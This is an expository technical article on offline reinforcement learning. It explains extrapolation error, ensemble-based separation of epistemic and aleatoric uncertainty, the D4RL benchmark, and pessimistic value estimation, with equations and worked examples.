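# Risk-averse objectives that penalise uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning

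## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. In the usual online form, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and outcomes, and does not act in the environment until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, so the agent would learn from treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the actions.

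A fixed dataset leaves many actions untried, and standard algorithms tend to overestimate the value of those actions. Many offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions whose outcome is uncertain, either because the data are limited (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty).

### States, values and the Bellman update

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write as

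$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

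A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s).$$

Following a policy through an episode produces a return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a \,\right].$$

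Waiting for whole episodes to finish is a slow way to estimate this quantity. The Bellman update revises the value of a state and action towards the reward plus the discounted estimated value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\left[\, Q(s',a') \,\right].$$

The right-hand side is the target of the update. It contains an estimate, so the procedure uses one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping. This is safe when the environment is known and every state and action is updated. Chen and colleagues prove that each round of updates then shrinks the largest gap between any two Q-functions by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the true values from any starting point. The classic Q-learning algorithm replaces the average over $a'$ with a maximum to estimate the values of the best possible policy.

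In robot control an action is a list of continuous numbers, such as the torques at each joint, and no program can list them all to find the maximum. Actor-critic algorithms get round this with two neural networks: one represents the policy (the actor), and the other, the critic, estimates the Q-function. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop in two steps:

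1. Policy evaluation. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, move the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$.
2. Policy improvement. Adjust the policy so that the actions it chooses score higher under the current critic.

The maximum has not gone away. It is implicit in the improvement step, which pushes the policy towards whatever action the critic rates highest.

### Why the loop fails on a fixed dataset

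In the evaluation step, the state, action, reward and next state all come from the dataset, but the current policy chooses the next action $a'$. If the policy has moved away from the behaviour policy (the one that collected the data), $a'$ may be an action that rarely or never appears in the dataset for that state. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call these out-of-distribution actions in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The critic still estimates their values by extrapolating from its fit elsewhere, and no recorded outcome corrects these estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

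A policy that only repeats the recorded behaviour cannot improve on it, so offline methods need to allow some departure from the dataset instead of forbidding all actions outside it.

Extrapolation error on its own can go either way. Maximisation gives it a direction. Take a state with ten actions whose true values are all 0, and suppose that each estimate carries an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Every single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is not. With $\varphi$ for the normal density and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution, its expected value is

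$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 10} \varepsilon_i\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54.$$

An algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated value therefore predicts a return of about 1.54 and gets 0. This overestimate grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions and puts the expected disappointment at 0.85 for three alternatives.

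The highest estimate can be biased upward even when the errors are not normal or independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves this for $m$ actions with the same true value. If the estimates average to that value across the actions but have mean squared error $C$, the highest estimate exceeds it by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this lower bound is one third, well below the excess of 1.54 expected with independent normal errors.

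In offline learning, the size of the errors varies between actions, and maximisation favours actions whose value estimates are least reliable. If all values rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the policy would be no worse. But if the data in the example covered nine of the ten actions well, their errors might have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the tenth action, absent from the data, would keep its standard deviation of 1. The untried action would then have the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when it did, that estimate would average about 0.9.

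Online algorithms can reduce overestimation with double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to select an action and another to evaluate it, so that an overestimate that leads to an action being selected does not also inflate its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes Q-learning's systematic overestimation to the maximisation inside the bootstrap target, and describes the common deep-learning version of double Q-learning as only a partial remedy. Double Q-learning also does little about missing data, because the second network has no more observations of an untried action than the first.

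Online learning corrects overestimated values mainly through interaction with the environment. An agent that overrates an action tries it, receives a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can even help, by leading the agent to unexplored places. An offline agent cannot try the action, so it cannot correct its estimate this way. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same constraint in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data span the states and actions that matter. In these terms, an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it.

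### How the error spreads

The overrated value does not stay where it arose, because the next Bellman update uses it as part of the target for the preceding state. Kumar and colleagues write this as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error of the Q-function after $k$ rounds, and $\delta_k$ the fresh error that round $k$ introduces. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, \zeta_{k-1}(s',a') \,\right].$$

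Each bootstrapped update carries over earlier error, scaled by the discount factor, and adds new error. The new error is likely to be large for out-of-distribution actions, since training never directly reduces the error there.

The ten-action example shows how fast this can build up. Suppose the states form a ring, every action has zero reward, and all ten actions in each state lead to the next state in the ring, so all true values are 0. Suppose also that each round of updates adds a new standard normal error to every estimate. After one round, the highest estimate in each state averages 1.54. In the second round, the targets already include the discounted error from the first, $0.99 \times 1.54 \approx 1.52$, and taking the maximum adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. After ten rounds the total is 14.7, and the limit is $1.54/(1-0.99)$, or about 154. Real critics do not draw fresh errors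 each round, so these numbers illustrate the compounding but cannot be used to predict the error of a particular network.

Kumar and colleagues illustrated the same process on a small grid, where the task was to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left but the behaviour policy mostly went to the bottom-right. Standard updates spread large errors from cells with little data to cells with plenty. Errors can therefore be large even in a well-covered state if the states after it are poorly covered.

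Experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues support this. They trained an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One was the full record of a noisy training run of a million steps, and another held a million steps from an expert. The third gives the strongest evidence, because two agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing store of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other agent did much worse in every trial. On the expert data, the agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

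More data of the same kind does not help much. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the estimated values were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues describe the typical learning curve as "unlearning", in which performance improves and then collapses as training continues. Offline training also causes trouble when actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared algorithms on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of moves, and found that the existing ones performed worse than the policy that had collected the data.

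Ordinary Q-learning does not always fail on a fixed dataset, and how badly it fails depends on what the dataset covers. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned effective behaviour from about 500,000 logged attempts with ordinary Q-learning, although further online practice still improved it considerably.

During training, only the actions can be unfamiliar, because every state comes from the dataset. In deployment, the policy's own choices also lead it into new states. Levine and colleagues give a bound in which the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length, even when the data list the correct action for every recorded state. The growth would be linear if the learner could collect correct actions for the states it visits itself.

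### Model-free and model-based methods

The methods described so far are model-free, meaning they estimate values directly from the recorded transitions. Model-based methods first use the dataset to fit a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train the policy partly on experience simulated with this model.

In the usual method, as Sims and colleagues describe it, the current policy starts from a state in the dataset and acts inside the learned model for $k$ steps. An actor-critic algorithm then trains on a mixture of the real data and these short simulated trajectories, called model rollouts. This lets the policy try actions missing from the dataset, though the predicted outcomes are only as good as the model. Rollouts are kept short because prediction errors build up from step to step, but Sims and colleagues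 found that cutting them short is itself a cause of failure.

Model-free and model-based methods both rely heavily on ensembles. An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from the same data, typically from different random starting weights. Training pushes the members towards similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to diverge elsewhere because little constrains them. This ensemble disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A model-free method can keep an ensemble of critics, while a model-based method usually keeps an ensemble of environment models and penalises simulated steps on which they disagree.

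### Keeping the policy close to the data

Levine and colleagues sort the remedies for value-based offline learning into two groups, and penalties for uncertainty are one of them. The main alternative is the policy constraint. With $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy and $D$ for some measure of the distance between policies, the improvement step becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi}\left[\, Q(s,a) \,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon,$$

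where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. If the policy never strays far, the critic rarely has to rate an action it has not seen. Fujimoto and colleagues built an early version, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative network proposes actions like those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks among the results.

The drawback of keeping a policy close to the recorded behaviour is that if that behaviour was poor, the policy usually will be too. Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes BCQ too strict. If the recorded behaviour was nearly random, a policy that must resemble it will also act nearly at random, even when the data would support something much better. Their method, BEAR, restricts which actions the policy may use but lets it choose freely among them. In their experiments, BCQ beat standard methods on expert data, and BEAR beat BCQ when the data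 came from a mediocre policy. An uncertainty penalty is looser still. It leaves every action available but lowers each action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is, so its success depends critically on how well that uncertainty is estimated.

### The D4RL benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators released as a common test. They train a policy on the dataset alone, then measure its performance in the simulator. The collection includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and driving, but its best-known tasks are three locomotion problems in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves in a vertical plane. Each task comes with several grades of dataset.

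| Grade | Origin of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and medium data | 2 million |

Medium datasets come from a single policy and cover a narrow range of behaviour. Medium-replay datasets are smaller but more varied, and medium-expert datasets test whether a method can pick out the better half of a mixture.

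To make tasks comparable, D4RL reports a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches a reference expert, which for locomotion is a soft actor-critic agent trained online. Policies can score above 100.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although the software behind its original datasets is no longer maintained. Their replacement library includes new locomotion datasets with stronger experts, so a score of 100 on those means a higher return than in D4RL. On some of this data, the algorithms score almost the same. On the new Hopper sets, six methods averaged between 94.5 and 96.1, and plain imitation of the recorded actions reached 95.4.

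D4RL's three locomotion tasks are a limited test of objectives that penalise uncertainty because they are deterministic. A given state and action always produce the same next state and reward, and only the starting position varies slightly at random. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment, of the kind found in financial markets and healthcare, among the properties that D4RL does not explore in depth. A high score on these tasks is therefore evidence that a method copes with thin data, but almost no evidence about how it handles chance.

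## Uncertainty from missing data and uncertainty from chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which environment is the true one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and would remain even if the true environment were known exactly. Both make the result of an action hard to predict, and they can produce identical forecasts.

A gambler has played one of two slot machines a thousand times and found that it pays 0 or 10 coins, each about half the time, with no pattern. Nobody has played the other machine, and the gambler knows only that its maker builds two versions in equal numbers, one that always pays 10 coins and one that never pays. The forecast for the next pull is the same for both machines, an even chance of 0 or 10 coins, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25.

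Now suppose the gambler has the plans of both machines. The gambler would learn almost nothing from the erratic machine's plans, because a thousand payouts with a standard deviation of 5 already give the average with a standard error of $5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.16$ coins, and the next payout would still be a coin flip. But the gambler could work out the untried machine's next payout exactly from its plans. The uncertainty is therefore almost all aleatoric for the erratic machine and all epistemic for the untried one.

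The two kinds of uncertainty are rarely this easy to separate for an untried machine. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that someone who does not know the true environment does not know how random it is either.

An agent can be cautious about either kind of uncertainty. Pessimism means lowering value estimates where data are scarce, so it counts against the untried machine. Risk aversion means preferring, among options with equal expected return, the one whose bad outcomes are less bad, so it counts against the erratic machine when compared with one that reliably pays 5.

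### Splitting the variance

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to divide the total. One is the law of total variance. Let $y$ be the outcome and $M$ a possible environment, drawn from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible environments given the dataset. Then

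$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{M}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid M\,]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The epistemic term measures how much the average outcome varies across the possible environments. The aleatoric term is the variance that remains, on average, once the environment is known.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with an ensemble, treating each member as an equally weighted candidate environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does this and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions.

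Suppose three members predict mean returns of 4, 6 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The aleatoric variance is 1. The average prediction is 6, so the epistemic variance is

$$\frac{(4-6)^2 + (6-6)^2 + (8-6)^2}{3} = \frac{8}{3} \approx 2.67,$$

and the total is 3.67. Three members that all predicted a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.91 would give the same total with no epistemic part at all. The variances add up but the standard deviations do not: here they are 1.63 and 1, against 1.91 for the total.

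### Splitting the entropy

The other decomposition replaces variance with entropy, written $H$, which measures how spread out a forecast is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. The total divides into

$$H[\,y\,] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[H[\,y \mid M\,]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; M)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the environment, which measures how much, on average, seeing the outcome would reveal about which environment is true. Another pull of the erratic machine reveals nothing about the environment, so its one bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. The untried machine also has one bit of uncertainty, but it is all epistemic because one pull reveals which version the machine is. If the two versions instead paid out 10% and 90% of the time, that bit would divide into 0.47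 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

Current software still uses this split. *probly* (2026), a library for machine learning with uncertainty estimates, applies it to ensembles of ten networks.

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn as well as on how much data is nearby. Depeweg and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 random moves in a small simulated world where crossing the upper edge sends the agent back to the lower one. The data were thinnest in the bottom right corner, but the epistemic term was highest in the top right, where the sudden jumps made the dynamics harder to learn.

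### Ensembles of return distributions

A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of returns, usually through its quantiles, rather than only the mean. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) shows that the spread of those quantiles reflects estimation error as well as aleatoric uncertainty, because the critic estimates the quantiles poorly where data are thin.

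Their remedy uses several distributional critics. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th quantile of the return according to a critic with weights $\theta$. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, y_i(\theta)\big].$$

The epistemic part is the variance between critics at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance across quantiles after each quantile has been averaged over the critics. The two add up to the total variance, which is entirely epistemic with no data and entirely aleatoric with unlimited data.

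For the three members above, whose predictions differ only in their means, this gives 2.67 and 1 again. The results differ when members disagree about the spread. If two critics predict normal distributions with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 3, the law of total variance gives an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0. The formulas of Clements and colleagues give 4 and 1, because they count uncertainty about how much the return varies as epistemic.

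Two critics, A and B, are enough to estimate both the epistemic and the aleatoric variance without bias. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between their matching quantiles. The aleatoric estimate is the covariance between their two sets of quantiles, because the critics' independent errors cancel out, leaving the spread they share.

Clements and colleagues tested the estimators online, on a small grid with a cliff. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but wind could blow the agent off. A safe path always returned 4. Agents that penalised aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe path. The agent that used a single network's quantile spread overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning.

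Bootstrapping weakens the epistemic estimate. When critics train on Bellman targets, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the one-step target rather than the whole return, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge. Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the critics share, so *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds the distance between the predictions and the target. If every critic predicts 10 where the targets average 4, the critics agree perfectly but the added term is large. In offline learning, this term can help only with recorded transitions, because an untried action has no target.

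### Why more of the same data may not help

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the usual measure, mutual information.

The proof uses an example with two regions. All training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals a single hidden bit, which was set beforehand by a fair coin toss and has no effect in region 0. The task is to predict a label in region 1. Region 0 corresponds to the gambler's erratic machine, and region 1 to the untried one.

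The training data are independent of the hidden bit, so the mutual information stays at one bit however large the dataset grows. Anyone who knew the bit could predict the label perfectly, so the aleatoric term is 0. The measure therefore classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic, although by definition it is aleatoric, because no amount of training data reduces it.

A natural reply is that "reducible" has always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts this but points out that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. Many methods rely on the unstated assumption that any additional data would come from the same source, for example when researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Young replaces the two categories with three.

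| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | In the casino |
|---|---|---|
| aleatoric | nothing | the next payout of the erratic machine |
| sample-reducible epistemic | more data from the same source | the remaining error in the erratic machine's average |
| mechanism-reducible epistemic | data from a different source | the version of the untried machine |

In offline learning, all the data come from the behaviour policy, so uncertainty about an action that this policy never takes is mechanism-reducible, meaning that it can be reduced by changing how the data are collected. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), epistemic uncertainty can persist even in large datasets when the behaviour policy is biased.

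A behaviour policy that takes the action very rarely helps little more than one that never takes it. If the policy pulls the untried machine once in 10,000 plays on average, 10,000 records have a 37% chance of containing no pull of that machine. Young proves more generally that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to how often the source visits the missing region.

Extra data from the same source can even raise the epistemic term. Young shows that the expected reduction from an additional observation $Z$ equals the information $Z$ gives about the hidden variable, minus the information it would still give if the answer to the query were already known. In the two-region setting, data from the familiar region give no information about the hidden variable on their own, so the first quantity is 0 and the epistemic term cannot fall on average.

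In a second construction that shows the increase, two candidate functions behave identically where the data lie but differ in scale outside that region. As data accumulate, they determine the part the candidates share more precisely, and the candidates' predictions at the query move apart. In Young's simulation, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) as the data grew from 2 points to 32.

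Collecting more data from the same source can test whether the uncertainty is of the kind that only a different source can remove. If the epistemic term falls significantly, it is not. The test gave the right answer in all ten runs on each of two simulated problems. However, it requires a reliable value for the epistemic term. This could be calculated in the simulations because the possible environments were known in advance, but an offline learner can only estimate it.

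### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young also proves two theorems about those estimates, under very different training conditions.

In one case, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The theorem assumes that there is a single best predictor and that training finds it, which can happen when networks train on an endless supply of new tasks that include the answers to the queries. For example, networks might learn from thousands of casinos, each with its own untried machine. Every network learns that such machines pay half the time, so they all forecast 50% for the next one, even though their data doesn't show which version this casino has.

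Young confirmed the collapse with the variant in which the versions pay 10% and 90% of the time. In ensembles of eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368 nats.

An offline ensemble trains on one fixed dataset and never sees the answer for an untried action. The other theorem comes closer to this case. It assumes a linear model with more weights than data points, labels without noise, and training that continues until the fit is exact. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training never moves the weights in directions on which the data have no bearing, so every member keeps its random starting values there. The ensemble's variance at a query $x$ is

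$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of the query that lies in those undetermined directions. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. With $\tau = 1$, starting weights of scale 0.1 make the estimate a hundred times too small, and starting weights of scale 10 make it a hundred times too large. Simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

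Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic term. But the factor in the theorem is the same for every query, so the ensemble still ranks queries correctly by uncertainty, and its members agree wherever the data determine the answer. An offline method that mainly needs to know which actions are less certain could use this ranking.

The ranking depends on the assumption that the true weights vary equally in all directions, as the starting weights do, which is not guaranteed for real networks. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that a network's uncertainty estimates depend on the choice of prior, meaning the assumptions built in before any data arrive, and that they remain brittle across environments. Practical ensembles, with limited training and early stopping, fall between Young's two cases. Neither theorem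 accounts for the way a critic's targets keep changing during training.

### Objections to the two categories

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that reducibility is not the only problem, because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy of a model's candidate predictions, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and these quantities can differ.

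They propose to start from a decision. Given beliefs $p$ about an unknown $z$ and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ for taking action $a$, uncertainty is the lowest expected loss one can achieve:

$$h[p] = \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

If the action is a point estimate and the loss is squared error, this is the variance. If the action is a forecast scored by the log of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, this is the entropy. The intended use of the estimate therefore determines which of the two decompositions to choose.

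The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ after unlimited data from a stated collection policy, which leads to Young's point by a different argument. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as only an estimator of this fall. In simple models where they could calculate the fall exactly, the estimate was poor with little data and improved with more. They still find it useful for choosing which data to collect next, possibly because it tracks short-run gains in knowledge better than long-run ones. This is of little use in offline learning, where no new data are collected.

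What counts as aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that what one model treats as irreducible noise may be predictable structure in a richer model. The erratic slot machine probably runs on a random-number program, and anyone who could read the program's internal state could predict every payout. Similarly, outcomes look more random in treatment records that omit a test result than they did to the physician who saw it.

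Kirchhof and colleagues found that the definitions in use openly contradict each other. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to "always pays" and "never pays", researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining candidate models would call it close to minimal. Disagreement is the more useful measure for choosing actions, because the action is worth 10 coins under one candidate and nothing under the other.

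### How well estimates separate the two kinds

Even with agreed definitions, the two kinds of uncertainty might be hard to estimate separately in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

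de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation alone does not show failure. If the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in the data, accurate estimates must correlate. They changed one kind at a time instead, shrinking the dataset to raise epistemic uncertainty and shuffling labels to raise aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved well: its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 in size with the effect of dataset size, which should have left it unchanged.

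The members' initial weights matter a great deal. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the networks barely disagreed, and each estimate responded strongly to the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of their result.

Real photographs have no known true values for either kind of uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions. The true epistemic and aleatoric variances had a rank correlation of 0.42. The estimates from neural-network ensembles had a rank correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true values. The team, which includes Mucsányi,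 concludes that entanglement is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not make the estimates accurate. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. All the methods' estimates came closer to the spread of plausible answers than to the full expected error, which includes the predictor's bias.

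Another of their tests resembles the offline problem. Models trained on white wines had to identify red wines as unfamiliar from epistemic uncertainty alone. Almost any method could do this when the red wines lay far from the training data. The researchers also compared only wines at equal distances from the training data, so that the red ones stood out mainly by unusual combinations of features. Ensembles did best in this comparison but scored only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. In offline reinforcement learning, an untried action in a familiar state is often a new combination of this sort.

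### What remains usable offline

For an offline learner, uncertainty from missing data need not be defined as reducible, because the learner will not receive more data before it acts. The relevant quantity is how much an action's value differs across plausible environments. Ensemble disagreement gives a rough ranking of actions by this difference, provided that the members start from different random weights and train separately.

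The size of the ensemble's disagreement is hard to interpret without calibration. *UNIQ* (2026), an offline method that lowers values in proportion to ensemble spread, includes a calibration step because the scale of the spread varies from task to task. Neither calibration nor any way of splitting the ensemble's variance can reveal a mistake that every member makes.

Estimates of randomness are most reliable where data are plentiful. A distributional critic trained on a thousand plays of a slot machine can learn how much the payouts vary. For an untried machine, the critic extrapolates the spread, so a risk-averse agent that relies on this estimate may be reacting to missing data instead of chance.

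## The case for penalising actions the data do not cover

An agent that maximises expected return has no obvious reason to avoid epistemic uncertainty. In the casino, the erratic machine and the untried one both pay 5 coins on average, so for a single pull the agent should be indifferent between them. If the untried machine's average were even slightly higher, the agent should choose it. The argument for pessimism instead starts from the fact that an offline agent has only estimates of these averages.

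### From errors to a lower confidence bound

Estimates err most where data are thin, and maximisation favours overestimates. Chen and colleagues give an example in which collecting more data does not help. Two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0, with standard normal noise, and the dataset contains $N-1$ observations of the better action and one of the worse. An agent that picks the action with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large $N$ is. As $N$ grows, the exact loss approaches 0.16, the probability that the single observation of the worse action exceeds 1.

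The final premise is that a lower confidence bound limits this damage. The agent ranks each action by $\hat r_a - b_a$, its average observed reward minus a penalty. The penalty must be wide enough that, with high probability, every true mean $r_a$ lies within $b_a$ of its estimate. Chen and colleagues use

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $N_a$ the number of observations of action $a$, and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. With $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.09 for an action with 1,000 observations and 2.96 for an action with one. In the example, the single observation of the worse action would now have to exceed about 3.9 to mislead the agent, which happens in about one dataset in 18,000.

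The general guarantee takes one line. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound. If all the intervals hold, then

$$r_{a^*} \;\le\; (\hat r_{a^*} - b_{a^*}) + 2b_{a^*} \;\le\; (\hat r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) + 2b_{a^*} \;\le\; r_{\hat a} + 2b_{a^*}.$$

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action, regardless of the uncertainty about the other actions. For an agent that picks the highest estimate, the same reasoning gives a bound of $b_{a^*} + b_{\hat a}$, which is large if the chosen action has little data. For an optimistic agent, which adds $b_a$ instead of subtracting it, the bound is $2b_{\hat a}$. Optimism therefore suits online learning, where trying the chosen action narrows its interval.

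The proof also works with any other action in place of $a^*$. So if the data do not cover the best action, the agent still does almost as well as the best action they do cover.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of an episode of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. At each step $h$ it does the following:

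1. Estimate the Bellman update $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1}(s,a)$ from the data.
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and clip the result to the range of returns that are still possible.
3. In each state, select the action with the highest penalised value, and pass that value back to the preceding step.

The penalty is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error of the estimated update for every state and action at once. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

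$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\,\big],$$

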